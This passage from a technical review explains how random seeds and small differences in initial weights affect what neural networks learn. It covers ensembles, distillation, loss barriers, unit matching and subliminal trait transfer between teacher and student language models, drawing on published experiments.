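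The frequency a unit learns depends on its initial weights. With small initial weights, each unit trains almost independently of the others, and its frequencies grow in parallel. A frequency grows faster if its magnitudes are large and its output phase is close to twice its input phase. He and colleagues measured the misalignment as D, the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase. Growth is proportional to cos D, so a badly misaligned frequency shrinks at first, while training gradually aligns its phases. When they varied the starting magnitude and D, the frequencies that started with large magnitudes and small misalignments had the largest magnitudes after 10,000 training steps.

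In a separate run, they trained on only 75 per cent of the pairs, with strong weight decay. The network first memorised the training pairs, while all the frequencies in a unit grew at different speeds. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies while the leading one continued to grow, and the test loss fell sharply. The ℓ2 penalty thus completed the selection that had begun with the initial weights, but it did not make the units converge on one common frequency.

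The initial weights select which frequencies the network learns, but they don't explain why it learns cosine waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) traces the cosine waves to the training data. It examines which statistics of the training set enter the leading terms of the gradient and why these terms act on each frequency almost separately. Its experiments use modular addition data with some randomly corrupted labels.

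### Representations of other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set, has a neutral element and can be undone. The 24 ways of reordering four objects also form a group, where the operation is to carry out one reordering after another. The order of the two elements matters for reorderings but not for modular addition, which is therefore called Abelian.

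A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible if it cannot be split into smaller representations. For Abelian groups, the matrices in an irreducible representation are single complex numbers, and in modular addition each irreducible representation corresponds to a Fourier frequency. Other groups also have irreducible representations with larger matrices.

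Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found in *A Toy Model of Universality* that networks trained on group operations use the group's irreducible representations, but that which ones a network learns varies from run to run. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study two-layer networks with squared activation, trained on every pair of group elements. They prove that, with probability one over the random initial weights, every unit converges to a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate. In experiments on a non-Abelian group of 21 elements, the leading units each ended up with one representation, and the network reached perfect accuracy.

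The proof concerns a simplified loss that is accurate while the network's outputs are small. Over any fixed training time, the simplified and true training paths stay close if the output scale is small enough. This guarantee weakens as training continues, but the convergence result describes the limit of infinite training time.

For Abelian groups, He and colleagues also prove which representation wins. If the input and output weights start with matching magnitudes and all phases start aligned, the representation with the largest initial magnitude takes over the unit. In that case, each magnitude α changes at a rate proportional to

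α² − cα,

where c is the same for all representations at any given moment and comes from keeping the weight vectors at a fixed length. This is the toy rule da/dt = a² with a common shrinkage added. The shrinkage does not affect the ratio of two magnitudes, so the larger one pulls ahead. Even a narrow lead is enough. According to their bound, a leader that starts 1 per cent ahead of its closest competitor needs only about a third more time to become 100 times larger than one that starts 10 per cent ahead.

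Aligned phases are a simplifying assumption in the race, because real initial weights have random phases. He and colleagues analyse phase alignment separately, for a unit that contains only one representation. The result for Abelian groups also excludes representations that equal their own complex conjugate, which rules out modular addition with an even modulus.

If the initial weights have no preferred direction, all the frequencies of an Abelian group of this kind are equally likely to win. He and colleagues proved this and observed a nearly even split in a network with 1,024 units trained on a group of 15 elements. The odds are uneven in non-Abelian groups. A representation with d × d matrices has d² coefficients, and its squared initial magnitude is on average proportional to d, so larger representations tend to start ahead. They won more often in the group of reorderings of four objects,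 although smaller representations can reach a higher value of the quantity that training maximises. The initial weights influenced the outcome more than the quality of the final solutions did.

### Units that differ while networks agree

In the group tasks, the seed determines what each unit learns, but a wide network learns every frequency whatever the seed. All 11 frequencies appeared among the 512 units of the modular addition network. If each unit's frequency is an independent, uniform draw, the chance that at least one frequency is missing from that network is below 10⁻²⁰. With 20 units, between one and two of the 11 frequencies would be missing on average, and which ones were missing would depend on the seed. Wide networks from two seeds therefore differ unit by unit, but they have nearly the same overall collection of features and compute nearly the same scores.

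Extra units do not have this effect in Allen-Zhu and Li's setting, where a network with as many as k units per class still lacks one of the two features. Once some units have learned one feature, the network correctly classifies almost all the examples that contain the other. The shared loss therefore falls quickly, and the gradient towards the other feature fades for every unit of the class. In the group analyses, the outputs are so small while the units are settling on frequencies that one unit's progress does not reduce another's gradient, and each unit can settle independently.

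## What ensembles and distillation show about seed differences

Averaging the outputs of identical networks changes nothing, so if averaging improves accuracy, the networks must differ. The size of the gain gives a lower limit on how much they differ. If an ensemble classifies 5 per cent more of the test images correctly than its members do on average, the members must disagree with it on at least 5 per cent of the images on average. The absence of a gain does not prove that the networks are the same, because they can make different mistakes that averaging does not correct.

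### Ten networks and their average

In December 2020, Allen-Zhu and Li measured such gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes. They used two types of residual network (ResNet), a convolutional network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. Both types have 28 layers, with ResNet-28-2 twice the standard width and ResNet-28-10 ten times. They trained ten networks of each type, changing only the random seed, until each classified almost every training image correctly.

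The experiment compared a single network with four alternatives. The ensemble averages the outputs of the ten networks. The summed model puts ten networks side by side and trains them together on their combined output. Distillation trains a new network of the original size to match both the ensemble's output probabilities and the true labels. Self-distillation does the same with one trained network of the same type in place of the ensemble. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, and its last row is a kernel model with neural tangent kernel (NTK) features.

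| Model and data | One model | Ensemble of ten | Summed model | Distilled | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2, CIFAR-100 | 76.38 (±0.23) | 81.13 | 73.18 | 79.03 | 78.12 |
| ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 81.51 (±0.16) | 84.69 | 81.83 (sum of four) | 83.81 | 83.56 |
| ResNet-28-2, CIFAR-10 | 95.22 (±0.14) | 96.33 | 95.02 | 96.16 | 95.78 |
| ResNet10-2 NTK, CIFAR-10 | 69.15 (best of ten) | 73.29 | 74.71 | 68.82 | 66.09 |

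The ten ResNet-28-2 networks have almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-100, but their ensemble is 4.75 points more accurate. On average, each network must therefore disagree with the ensemble on at least 475 of the 10,000 test images. The wider ResNet-28-10 gains only 3.18 points from averaging, partly because it makes fewer errors. Averaging removes 20 per cent of the narrow network's errors and 17 per cent of the wide one's.

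Ten networks summed and trained on one shared loss have as many weights as the ensemble and could represent the same function, but on CIFAR-100 they do worse than a single ResNet-28-2. The ensemble's gain therefore depends on training the networks separately. In the multi-view account, the jointly trained networks behave like one network with more units, which still learns only one of a class's two features. Networks trained on separate losses each learn their own selection of features, and one network often has features that another lacks.

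### Why ensembles of kernel models also gain

The kernel model in the table gains about four points from averaging. This is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's remark that an ensemble of kernel methods "does not help at all", because the remark concerns runs that share the same features. In the experiment, each model took its features from the gradients of a different randomly initialised network of finite width. Even if every model reached the unique solution for its own kernel, the ten models would still compute different functions.

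The ensemble is one weighted sum of all the features in the ten models. Training the summed model searches over all such sums, so it can make better use of the same features. The summed model reached 74.71 per cent, against 73.29 for the ensemble. This is the reverse of the result for neural networks and suggests that the kernel ensemble gains from having more prescribed features.

Distillation also fails for the kernel model, which scores 68.82 per cent after training on the ensemble's outputs, slightly below the best single model. The student's features are fixed, so it cannot acquire those of the other nine models. Self-distillation gave mixed results, lowering the accuracy of the ResNet10-2 kernel model but raising that of a 16-layer one from 68.32 to 70.61 per cent.

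### How soft labels expose the missing feature

Allen-Zhu and Li's theory explains why an ensemble is more accurate than a single network and why distillation can pass that gain on to one network. A single network's error is about half of μ, the proportion of single-view examples. They prove that an ensemble's error is at most 0.01μ, and that the number of networks it needs grows only as a power of log k, where k is the number of classes.

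If a network is equally likely to learn either of a class's two features, the probability that no member of a ten-network ensemble learns a given feature is about one in a thousand. When one feature is less likely to be learned, a larger ensemble is needed to make its absence as rare. In the earlier example, where networks learn the weaker feature in 21 per cent of runs, it is missing from all ten about 9 per cent of the time.

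Averaging dilutes the score from a feature that only a few members have learned. The diluted score can still be the highest because features from other classes are very weak in the theorem's single-view examples.

Distillation uses the traces of other classes in an image. Suppose an image of class 1 contains both features of its own class at full strength and a class 2 feature, v₃, with weight 0.1. The ensemble has learned all the features and gives the two classes scores of about 2 and 0.1. A network that has learned only v₄ for class 2 gives that class a score of 0. It already classifies the image correctly, so the true label provides almost no gradient. But to match the ensemble's 0.1, it needs a unit that responds to v₃, so it learns a missing feature of class 2 from images of class 1. In the example from Microsoft Research, an ensemble might rate the car with cat-like headlights as 10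 per cent cat.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a student trained from new random weights on the same examples also reaches an error of at most 0.01μ. For self-distillation, the bound is 0.26μ if the two features of each class are about equally strong. Two independent networks learn the same feature in about half of the classes, so together they learn about three quarters of all features. The missing quarter accounts for an error of about 0.25μ.

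In the experiments on CIFAR-100, distillation transfers only part of the ensemble's gain, 56 per cent for ResNet-28-2 and 72 per cent for ResNet-28-10. Self-distillation improves ResNet-28-2 by 1.74 points, even though the teacher is no better than an ordinary network. Allen-Zhu and Li found that repeating self-distillation adds very little, although by the counting argument a second round would cover seven eighths of the features and so bring half the gain of the first.

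They also distilled the same ensemble into ten students with different seeds. The ResNet-28-2 students average 78.94 per cent on CIFAR-100, and their ensemble reaches 80.35, still below the original ensemble's 81.13. Ensembling the students therefore gains 1.41 points, compared with 4.75 for networks trained on the true labels. Only the training labels have changed, so different seeds and a non-convex training problem do not guarantee a large gain. The remaining gain shows that the students still compute somewhat different functions.

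### Bad local minima and unstructured data

Allen-Zhu and Li's networks all had nearly zero training loss and about 100 per cent training accuracy, and the standard deviation of their test accuracy on CIFAR-100 was between 0.16 and 0.43 points. The gain from ensembling them therefore did not come from good runs making up for runs stuck in bad local minima.

They also tested whether averaging helps on data without the structure of photographs. The inputs were random Gaussian vectors or mixtures of Gaussians. A small network, hidden from the models being trained, assigned each input to one of ten classes. Ensembles gave no consistent gain, whether the labelling network was linear, fully connected, convolutional or residual. In one setting with linear labels, the best single network reached 80.3 per cent accuracy and the best ensemble 79.6. Ensembles did not help consistently even when 10 per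 cent of the labels were wrong, although one might expect averaging to cancel some of that noise.

This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of ensembling, because it measures each ensemble against the best of its ten members, not their average. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.5 to 1 point, and the best of ten runs is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so an ensemble that only matches its best member may score about a point higher than its average member. Even that gain would remove only a few per cent of the errors, compared with about a fifth on CIFAR-100.

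### Evidence for several views in photographs

Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether real images offer several sufficient features by training new upper layers on the output of a trained ResNet's middle layers. For one version of ResNet-28-4, this output has 128 channels, each produced by one learned filter. Networks that received all 128 channels averaged 78.53 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, and networks that received an eighth of them averaged 74.93. The corresponding ensembles of eight networks scored almost the same, at 81.84 and 81.74 per cent.

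Each of the eight restricted networks received a different eighth of the channels, so their ensemble still had access to all of them. The result fits the idea that different channels carry separate evidence for the same class. But the networks differed because the experiment withheld channels, so it does not show that different seeds lead networks to use different channels. On that point, Allen-Zhu and Li present heat maps in which ten ResNet-34 networks rely on different parts of the same car photographs.

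A stronger test would identify the features that each network uses for each image. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) notes that Allen-Zhu and Li do not discuss how to do this. It proposes its own measure, defined for one model and one input. This measure is not directly related to Allen-Zhu and Li's features, which are common to many inputs.

### Ensembles of language models

Ensembles also help language models that train repeatedly on a limited amount of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They measured loss on new text as the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token. A model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57 and an ensemble of eight such models had a loss of 3.32, so the ensemble gave the correct token a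 probability about 28 per cent higher on geometric average.

The single model used the weight decay that worked best for it, 16 times the usual value. Even this strong ℓ2 penalty left large differences between the seeds. Kim and colleagues estimated that the loss of an ensemble whose members use the same settings as the single model approaches 3.34 as members are added. When the members use half as much weight decay and twice as many passes through the data, the estimated limit falls to 3.27.

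Training the models jointly removed nearly all the benefit, as it had for image networks. In an early experiment by Kim and colleagues, ten models trained as one beat a single model by only 0.02. Distillation again worked well. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of real text and text generated by the ensemble of eight. Its loss was 3.36, which preserved 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement. Self-distillation also improved on the ordinary model. These students saw additional generated examples, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's saw only new labels for the original ones. Kim and colleagues suggest the multi-view account as the explanation, but these experiments do not show which features each model learned.

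### Variance reduction and larger models

A simpler explanation is that each network outputs the right answer plus random noise, and averaging cancels the noise. Microsoft Research argues against this because 100 networks are typically no better than ten, although more averaging should cancel more noise. This is weak evidence, because averaging ten independent errors already removes 90 per cent of their variance, and the next 90 networks can remove only another 9 per cent. Microsoft Research has a better argument from distillation. If the average of many networks is the right answer plus an error they all share, it is unclear why a student should learn more from that average than from the true labels.

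The rate at which ensembles improve fits the noise explanation at least as well as the multi-view one. Kim and colleagues found that the gap between an ensemble's loss and its limit shrinks roughly as 1/K, where K is the number of networks, as it would if averaging were reducing independent noise. In the multi-view model with equally strong features, the remaining error would halve with each additional network. Features of many different strengths could produce a slower decline, so the result does not rule out the multi-view explanation.

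The two explanations can both be true. For squared error, the ensemble's gain over the members' average error always equals the average squared distance between the members' predictions and the ensemble's, so every gain is a reduction in variance. The multi-view account offers a possible cause of that variance. No such identity holds for classification accuracy. As Allen-Zhu and Li point out, averaging networks that guess at random lowers their cross-entropy loss but leaves their accuracy at chance.

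Dern and colleagues argue that ensembles often help because they resemble larger single models. Their theory covers models with random fixed features, but they also trained ordinary three-layer networks to predict California house prices. Ensembles did about as well as single networks with the same total number of parameters. They cite similar findings for image networks, where an ensemble's predictions correlated strongly with those of one wider network.

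Allen-Zhu and Li's figures partly support this view. A ResNet-28-10, which has about 25 times as many parameters as a ResNet-28-2, reaches 81.51 per cent accuracy, close to the 81.13 per cent of ten separately trained ResNet-28-2 networks averaged together. Ten narrow networks trained together as one summed model do not match that ensemble.

The language models are evidence against a general equivalence. Kim and colleagues extrapolated from models of four sizes that a single model's loss would never fall below 3.43, however large the model. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models already did better, and the two estimated limits for larger ensembles of such models, 3.34 and 3.27, are lower still. All three limits are extrapolations, but the single-model estimates varied by at most 0.02 across three seeds.

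### Useful differences without separate starting weights

Real training also uses a random data order, which Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem leaves out. Kim and colleagues built ensembles from models that differed only in their initial weights or only in their data order. Either difference alone gave most of the benefit, and data order helped slightly more. The initial weights therefore cannot be the only source of useful differences between language models.

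Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, tested whether networks must lie in separate basins to differ in ways that help an ensemble. A basin is a region of the loss landscape in which averaging the weights of two networks does not raise the loss much. On CIFAR-100, single ResNet20 networks averaged 73.44 per cent accuracy, and ensembles of five independently trained networks reached 78.15. To keep an ensemble in one basin, the researchers trained one network part of the way, then continued from that point five times with different data orders. This ensemble reached 75.92 per cent, which is about half the gain from ensembling independent networks.

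They then repeated the procedure but trained each continuation partly to match a different, independently trained network. The new ensemble stayed in one basin and reached 77.56 per cent. Adding the same distillation term to independent networks raised their ensemble only from 78.15 to 78.42 per cent, so better training targets alone do not explain the improvement. So networks in one basin can differ almost as usefully as independent ones, although here the differences had to be copied from networks in other basins. For vision transformers, another type of image network, more of the gap between the one-basin and independent ensembles remained.

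Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, built a better ensemble of language models from two seeds than from eight. Both ensembles used models with 1.8 billion parameters and a total of 256 passes through 100 million tokens. The ensemble of eight independent models, trained for 32 passes each, had a loss of 3.048. For the two-seed ensemble, they trained each model for 128 passes and saved a copy of its weights after every second pass, raising the learning rate after each save to move the model to different weights. After a warm-up, they also trained each copy to match the one before it. The ensemble of all 128 copies, averaged with coefficients fitted on separate text, had a loss of 3.003.

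The method changes several things at once and averages many more models, but that number does not fully explain its advantage. When it averaged only eight copies, it matched the eight-seed ensemble after about 67 passes. Separate seeds became more useful as the budget grew. Mandal and colleagues found that one seed was best up to about 128 passes, two up to about 256 and three up to about 512.

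## How early training magnifies small differences

Changing only the data order was enough to produce useful ensembles of language models, and far smaller changes are enough too. In many networks, training magnifies a difference in the last digit of one weight until the two runs' predictions differ as often as those of runs from unrelated seeds.

### Which source of randomness is enough

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied four sources of randomness one at a time: the initial weights, the order of the data, data augmentation (random crops and mirror images of the training photographs), and rounding in cuDNN, a graphics-processor library that trades exact repeatability for speed. In one test, that rounding changed the output of a single operation by 0.003 per cent. For each source, they trained 100 copies of a 14-layer ResNet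 on CIFAR-10, which reached about 90 per cent accuracy.

| What differed between the runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Images on which two runs disagree | Gain from averaging two runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% | 1.81 |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.83 |
| cuDNN rounding | 0.22 | 10.5% | 1.76 |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
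| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% | 1.82 |

For the last row, Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in the first layer to the next number the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one such pair of networks, accuracy differed by 0.18 points after the first epoch (one pass through the training data), by 2.33 after the second and by 10.42 after the third. By the end of training, the gap had closed to 0.12 points.

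The result also held for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Two runs disagreed on 20.6 per cent of images after a one-bit change and on 20.7 per cent when every source of randomness varied. On handwritten digits, the one-bit change caused less disagreement than varying every source, 0.30 per cent against 0.56 per cent.

Jordan (2023) points out in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* that other studies rank the sources of randomness differently. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found that data order mattered less than the initial weights when the learning rate was below its best value. Bhojanapalli and others (2021) found that fixing the initial weights reduced disagreement between runs but fixing the data order did not, while Bouthillier and others (2021) found that data order mattered more. Jordan reproduced the one-bit result but found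 that it depends on how long training lasts. These findings are compatible if training magnifies differences by varying amounts. When magnification is strong, any difference grows to full size, and when it is weak, a larger initial difference leaves a larger final one.

The one-bit result also limits how far Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem explains practical networks. In the theorem, the network usually learns the feature with the best-aligned unit. Changing the last digit of one weight could change the learned feature only if two features were nearly tied, so almost every class would keep its feature. The ResNets in the table disagreed as much after this change as after redrawing all the weights. The theorem leaves out random batches and augmentation, so the two results do not contradict each other. But in networks like these, the initial weights probably do not determine the outcome as directly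 as the theorem describes.

### Why the gap grows

In a kernel method with a ridge penalty, each step of gradient descent brings two runs closer together if the step is not too large. A step of size η multiplies a small gap between two runs by about 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the gap. The gap shrinks when ηh is between 0 and 2. It grows when h is negative, as it can be on a non-convex loss, or when ηh is greater than 2, because each step then overshoots by more than the original gap.

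The two-weight model with the loss (uv − 1)² shows how training magnifies small differences. Near the origin, the curvature along u = v is −2, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies a small displacement along that line by 1.2. Two runs that start almost at the same point, (0.000001, 0.000001) and (−0.000001, −0.000001), are close to (1, 1) and (−1, −1) after 100 steps. Both compute the same function here, but in a larger network a similar split can lead runs to learn different features.

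Summers and Dinneen found that a one-bit change never altered a test prediction in linear classifiers, whose loss is convex, and that runs with and without the change stayed close together throughout training. Adding one fully connected hidden layer raised the standard deviation of accuracy from zero to 0.28 points.

### When the outcome becomes fixed

Two research groups had already asked how long a network remains sensitive to small differences. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained a network for k steps, made two copies and finished training them with different data orders and augmentations. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two copies' final weights. They called a network stable if the barrier, the largest rise in error above the average of the two ends, was below 2 percentage points.

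When the two copies separated at the start of training, from identical weights, only a small network for handwritten digits was stable. For the larger networks, the error halfway between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. A ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 became stable after 2,000 steps, or 3 per cent of training, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet after 20 per cent. Copies made later have less time to separate, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a full-length training run for every copy and got the same results.

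*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) measured the neural tangent kernel during the same period. In a ResNet-20, the kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs, while the barrier between copies was disappearing. The researchers then froze the kernel at different points and continued training only the linear model it defines. A kernel frozen after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of the initial kernel, and one frozen after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs matched the full network. The network is therefore most sensitive to noise while it is learning its features fastest, and later training looks more like a kernel method with learned features. This correlation in timing does not prove that feature learning causes the sensitivity.

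Early training can settle which basin a network ends in while later noise continues to change its individual answers. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 copies identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and only then let the noise differ, and the accuracies still varied almost as much as when the copies differed from the start. This seems to conflict with the evidence from barriers, but a spread in accuracy does not show that barriers separate the copies. Fort and colleagues found that copies separated late in training end in one basin but still make somewhat different predictions.

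### The Butterfly Effect experiments

Different data orders introduce new noise at every step, so these experiments could not show how small a disturbance is enough to make two runs diverge. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed this noise in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network to step t, copied it, changed the weights of one copy once, and finished training both with the same batches, the same augmentations and deterministic arithmetic. Without the change, the two copies ended up identical.

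Their main network was a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for about 25,000 steps. They changed its weights either by a step along the gradient of a randomly chosen batch or by Gaussian noise in all directions, with both scaled relative to the size of the initial weights. At the start of training, a batch step of 0.01 per cent of the weights' size produced a large barrier in the training loss. They then applied changes of this size to fewer and fewer weights. Changing a single weight, about one in a million, was still enough to produce a barrier, though this change was well below the noise from hardware rounding.

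The same changes had much less effect when the researchers made them 0.5 per cent of the way through training. Halfway through, only changes of about 10 per cent of the initial scale left any barrier. Early on, both kinds of change produced high barriers, so the sensitivity did not depend on a particular direction, though direction mattered more later.

A barrier might only mean that one copy had reordered its hidden units. Kwok and colleagues used an algorithm to reorder one network's units to match the other's, but this did not lower the barriers. A better algorithm might find an ordering that does, although the same kind of algorithm does lower barriers somewhat between networks with unrelated initial weights. They also used a similarity score to compare the outputs of the copies' last block of layers. Larger and earlier changes made these outputs less similar, and pairs with less similar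 outputs made more accurate ensembles. Both results suggest that the copies had learned different functions.

Some training settings reduced the sensitivity:

- The learning rate usually rises from a low value during a warm-up at the start of training. Extending the warm-up from 2 to 20 per cent of training made the outcome more stable.
- A ResNet-8 with wider layers and a similar number of weights was the most stable single variant. The researchers suspect that it behaves more like the linearised, infinitely wide network.
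- Combining the two made training more stable still, but a change at initialisation still produced a barrier.

According to the paper's main text, weight decay reduced stability, but according to an appendix, it slightly increased stability, especially just after initialisation. The paper contradicts itself in a similar way about batch size. Weight decay doesn't stop the copies from separating in either account, whereas an ℓ2 penalty does in a kernel method.

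Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between the weights grew more slowly than exponentially, and that the curves for changes of very different sizes nearly coincided. Repeated multiplication by a constant factor would instead make the distance grow exponentially and in proportion to the original change. However, *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) shows a clear exponential phase of about 30 epochs in a small network trained on handwritten digits at a high learning rate.

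### Fine-tuning from a shared model

Two runs that separate after the sensitive period remain similar in many ways. When Lion and colleagues averaged the weights of five runs that had branched from one partly trained network, accuracy on CIFAR-100 changed by less than a point. Averaging five independently trained networks lowered it by about 68 points.

Fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on a new task, usually starts well after this period. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned copies of it on CIFAR-10. With changes of between 0.001 and 1 per cent of the initial scale, the barriers between the copies were 0.00, so the copies stayed in one basin. They still moved apart, to a distance of about 40 whether the change was the smallest or a thousand times larger. Fine-tuning from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 gave barriers of at most 0.01.

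Language models were less predictable. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a model that reads text, from versions saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, both about whether one sentence answers or follows from another, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. OLMo, a text-generating model with about a billion parameters, also became less stable with more pretraining on mathematics problems. Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pretraining may fit a model so closely to its pretraining text that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this.

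Fine-tuning also starts with some random weights, because a new task usually needs a new output layer. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites earlier work in which both these weights and the data order affected the results of fine-tuning BERT. Jordan found that repeated fine-tuning of the smaller BERT-Base gives models of nearly equal quality, whereas runs of BERT-Large differ in quality on new data.

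### Traits that pass between copies

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers, fine-tune a "student" model on the rest and ask it for its favourite animal. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Li, Ying and colleagues repeated the experiment with a copy of the teacher's underlying model as the student. The student chose the cat in 91.1 per cent of answers, compared with 2.9 per cent for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

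Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models, and gave a theorem about why a shared start matters. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs change by about Jδ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to match these outputs, its weights move by ηJᵀJδ. The inner product of this movement with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input.

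For example, suppose a model has two weights, p and q, and its useful output is p while its auxiliary output is p + q. Training moves the teacher from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1), which raises its auxiliary output from 2 to 2.1. A student that also starts at (1, 1) and is trained only to match the teacher's auxiliary output ends at (1.05, 1.05), so its useful output rises too. With the same training, a student that starts at (0, 3) has to lower its auxiliary output from 3 to 2.1. It ends at (−0.45, 2.55), with its useful output further from the teacher's than when it started.

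Cloud and colleagues also tested the idea on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs that its training ignored. A student trained only to match the three auxiliary outputs classified more than 50 per cent of the digits correctly. Li and colleagues used random noise as the student's inputs, and their student reached 75.16 per cent accuracy when it shared the teacher's initial weights and 9.52 per cent, about chance, when it did not.

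The theorem covers a single small step, but real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured how well the student's steps agreed with the direction that would teach it the trait. In the digit experiment, the agreement stayed weak but positive throughout training and contributed to the trait's transfer.

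Results in language models are mixed. Nief and colleagues found that transfer depended on the settings of LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. Transfer disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when training all the weights of a different, much smaller model.

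Tang and colleagues also tested whether a shared initialisation is necessary. They used Pythia models with 160 million parameters from a collection that van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, built to study the effect of seeds on pretraining. They counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than that of every control student:

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (points) |
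|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer does not require a shared initialisation, since it still occurred more often than chance would explain without one. In Pythia, the initial weights left a trace that survived pretraining on differently ordered data. That trace did not appear in OLMo models, where the researchers varied the training text instead of its order. Among the students above every control, the median rise was 2.1 points with shared initial weights, 2.5 points when both the initial weights and the text differed, and 9.6 points between copies of the same trained model.

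## Measuring the differences between networks trained from different seeds

Loss barriers, ensemble gains and transferred traits all show that two runs can differ, but each is sensitive to different properties of the networks. Every similarity measure ignores some kinds of difference, so whether two seeds produce "the same" network depends partly on the measure.

### The angle between two sets of weights

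The simplest measure treats each network's weights as one long vector, θ₁ or θ₂, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(θ₁, θ₂) = θ₁·θ₂ / (‖θ₁‖‖θ₂‖).

The cosine similarity of two weight vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) computed it for convolutional networks that reached accuracies between 64 and 90 per cent on CIFAR-10. Weights saved at different points of one training run were largely similar, but the weights of networks trained from different initialisations were "essentially orthogonal".

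Two random vectors with a million entries typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.001, so chance alone would produce this result. The finding therefore shows that training did not pull the runs towards a common direction.

The cosine also changes when the hidden units change order. The function max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) has incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and outgoing weights 1 and −1. Listing the same two units in the opposite order gives (0, 1), (1, 0), −1 and 1. The cosine between the two lists of weights is −0.5, although both describe the same function.

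### Barriers before and after reordering

The loss barrier, the largest rise in loss along the straight line between two networks' weights, also depends on the order of the units. The two versions of the small network compute the same function, but halfway between them both units have incoming weights (½, ½) and outgoing weights 0, so the output is zero for every input. The barrier can therefore be as high as the extra loss of a model that always predicts zero.

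Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that most loss barriers between independently trained networks come from differences in the order of their units. If the units of one network were suitably reordered, there would probably be no barrier on the straight line to the other. Their search algorithms did not find such orderings for standard networks, but this does not refute the conjecture.

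Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) developed three better methods for matching the units of two networks in *Git Re-Basin*. The first pairs units whose activations are correlated, the second pairs units with similar weights, and the third searches for an ordering that lowers the loss halfway between the networks. These methods removed the barrier between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, but only for networks many times wider than usual. The paper also gives an example in which no reordering removes the barrier.

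Kwok and colleagues found that the barriers between copies of a ResNet-20 remained after reordering, but their network was much narrower, so their finding does not conflict with these results. A barrier measured after reordering is also only an upper limit on the barrier under the best ordering, because a single layer of 512 units has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orderings and no algorithm can try them all.

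Two networks with a low barrier between them can still make different predictions. Fort and colleagues connected independently trained networks by curved paths along which accuracy stayed roughly constant, but the predictions changed along each path, and the networks at its ends computed different functions. Networks joined by straight low-loss paths within one basin can also disagree, as ensembles built from a single basin show.

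### Matching hidden units

A network's activations show its features more directly than its weights do. Researchers run both networks on the same inputs and record each hidden unit's outputs. They then compute the correlation between each unit of one network and each unit of the other, and find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average correlation. Reordering the units or multiplying a unit's output by a positive constant does not change this average.

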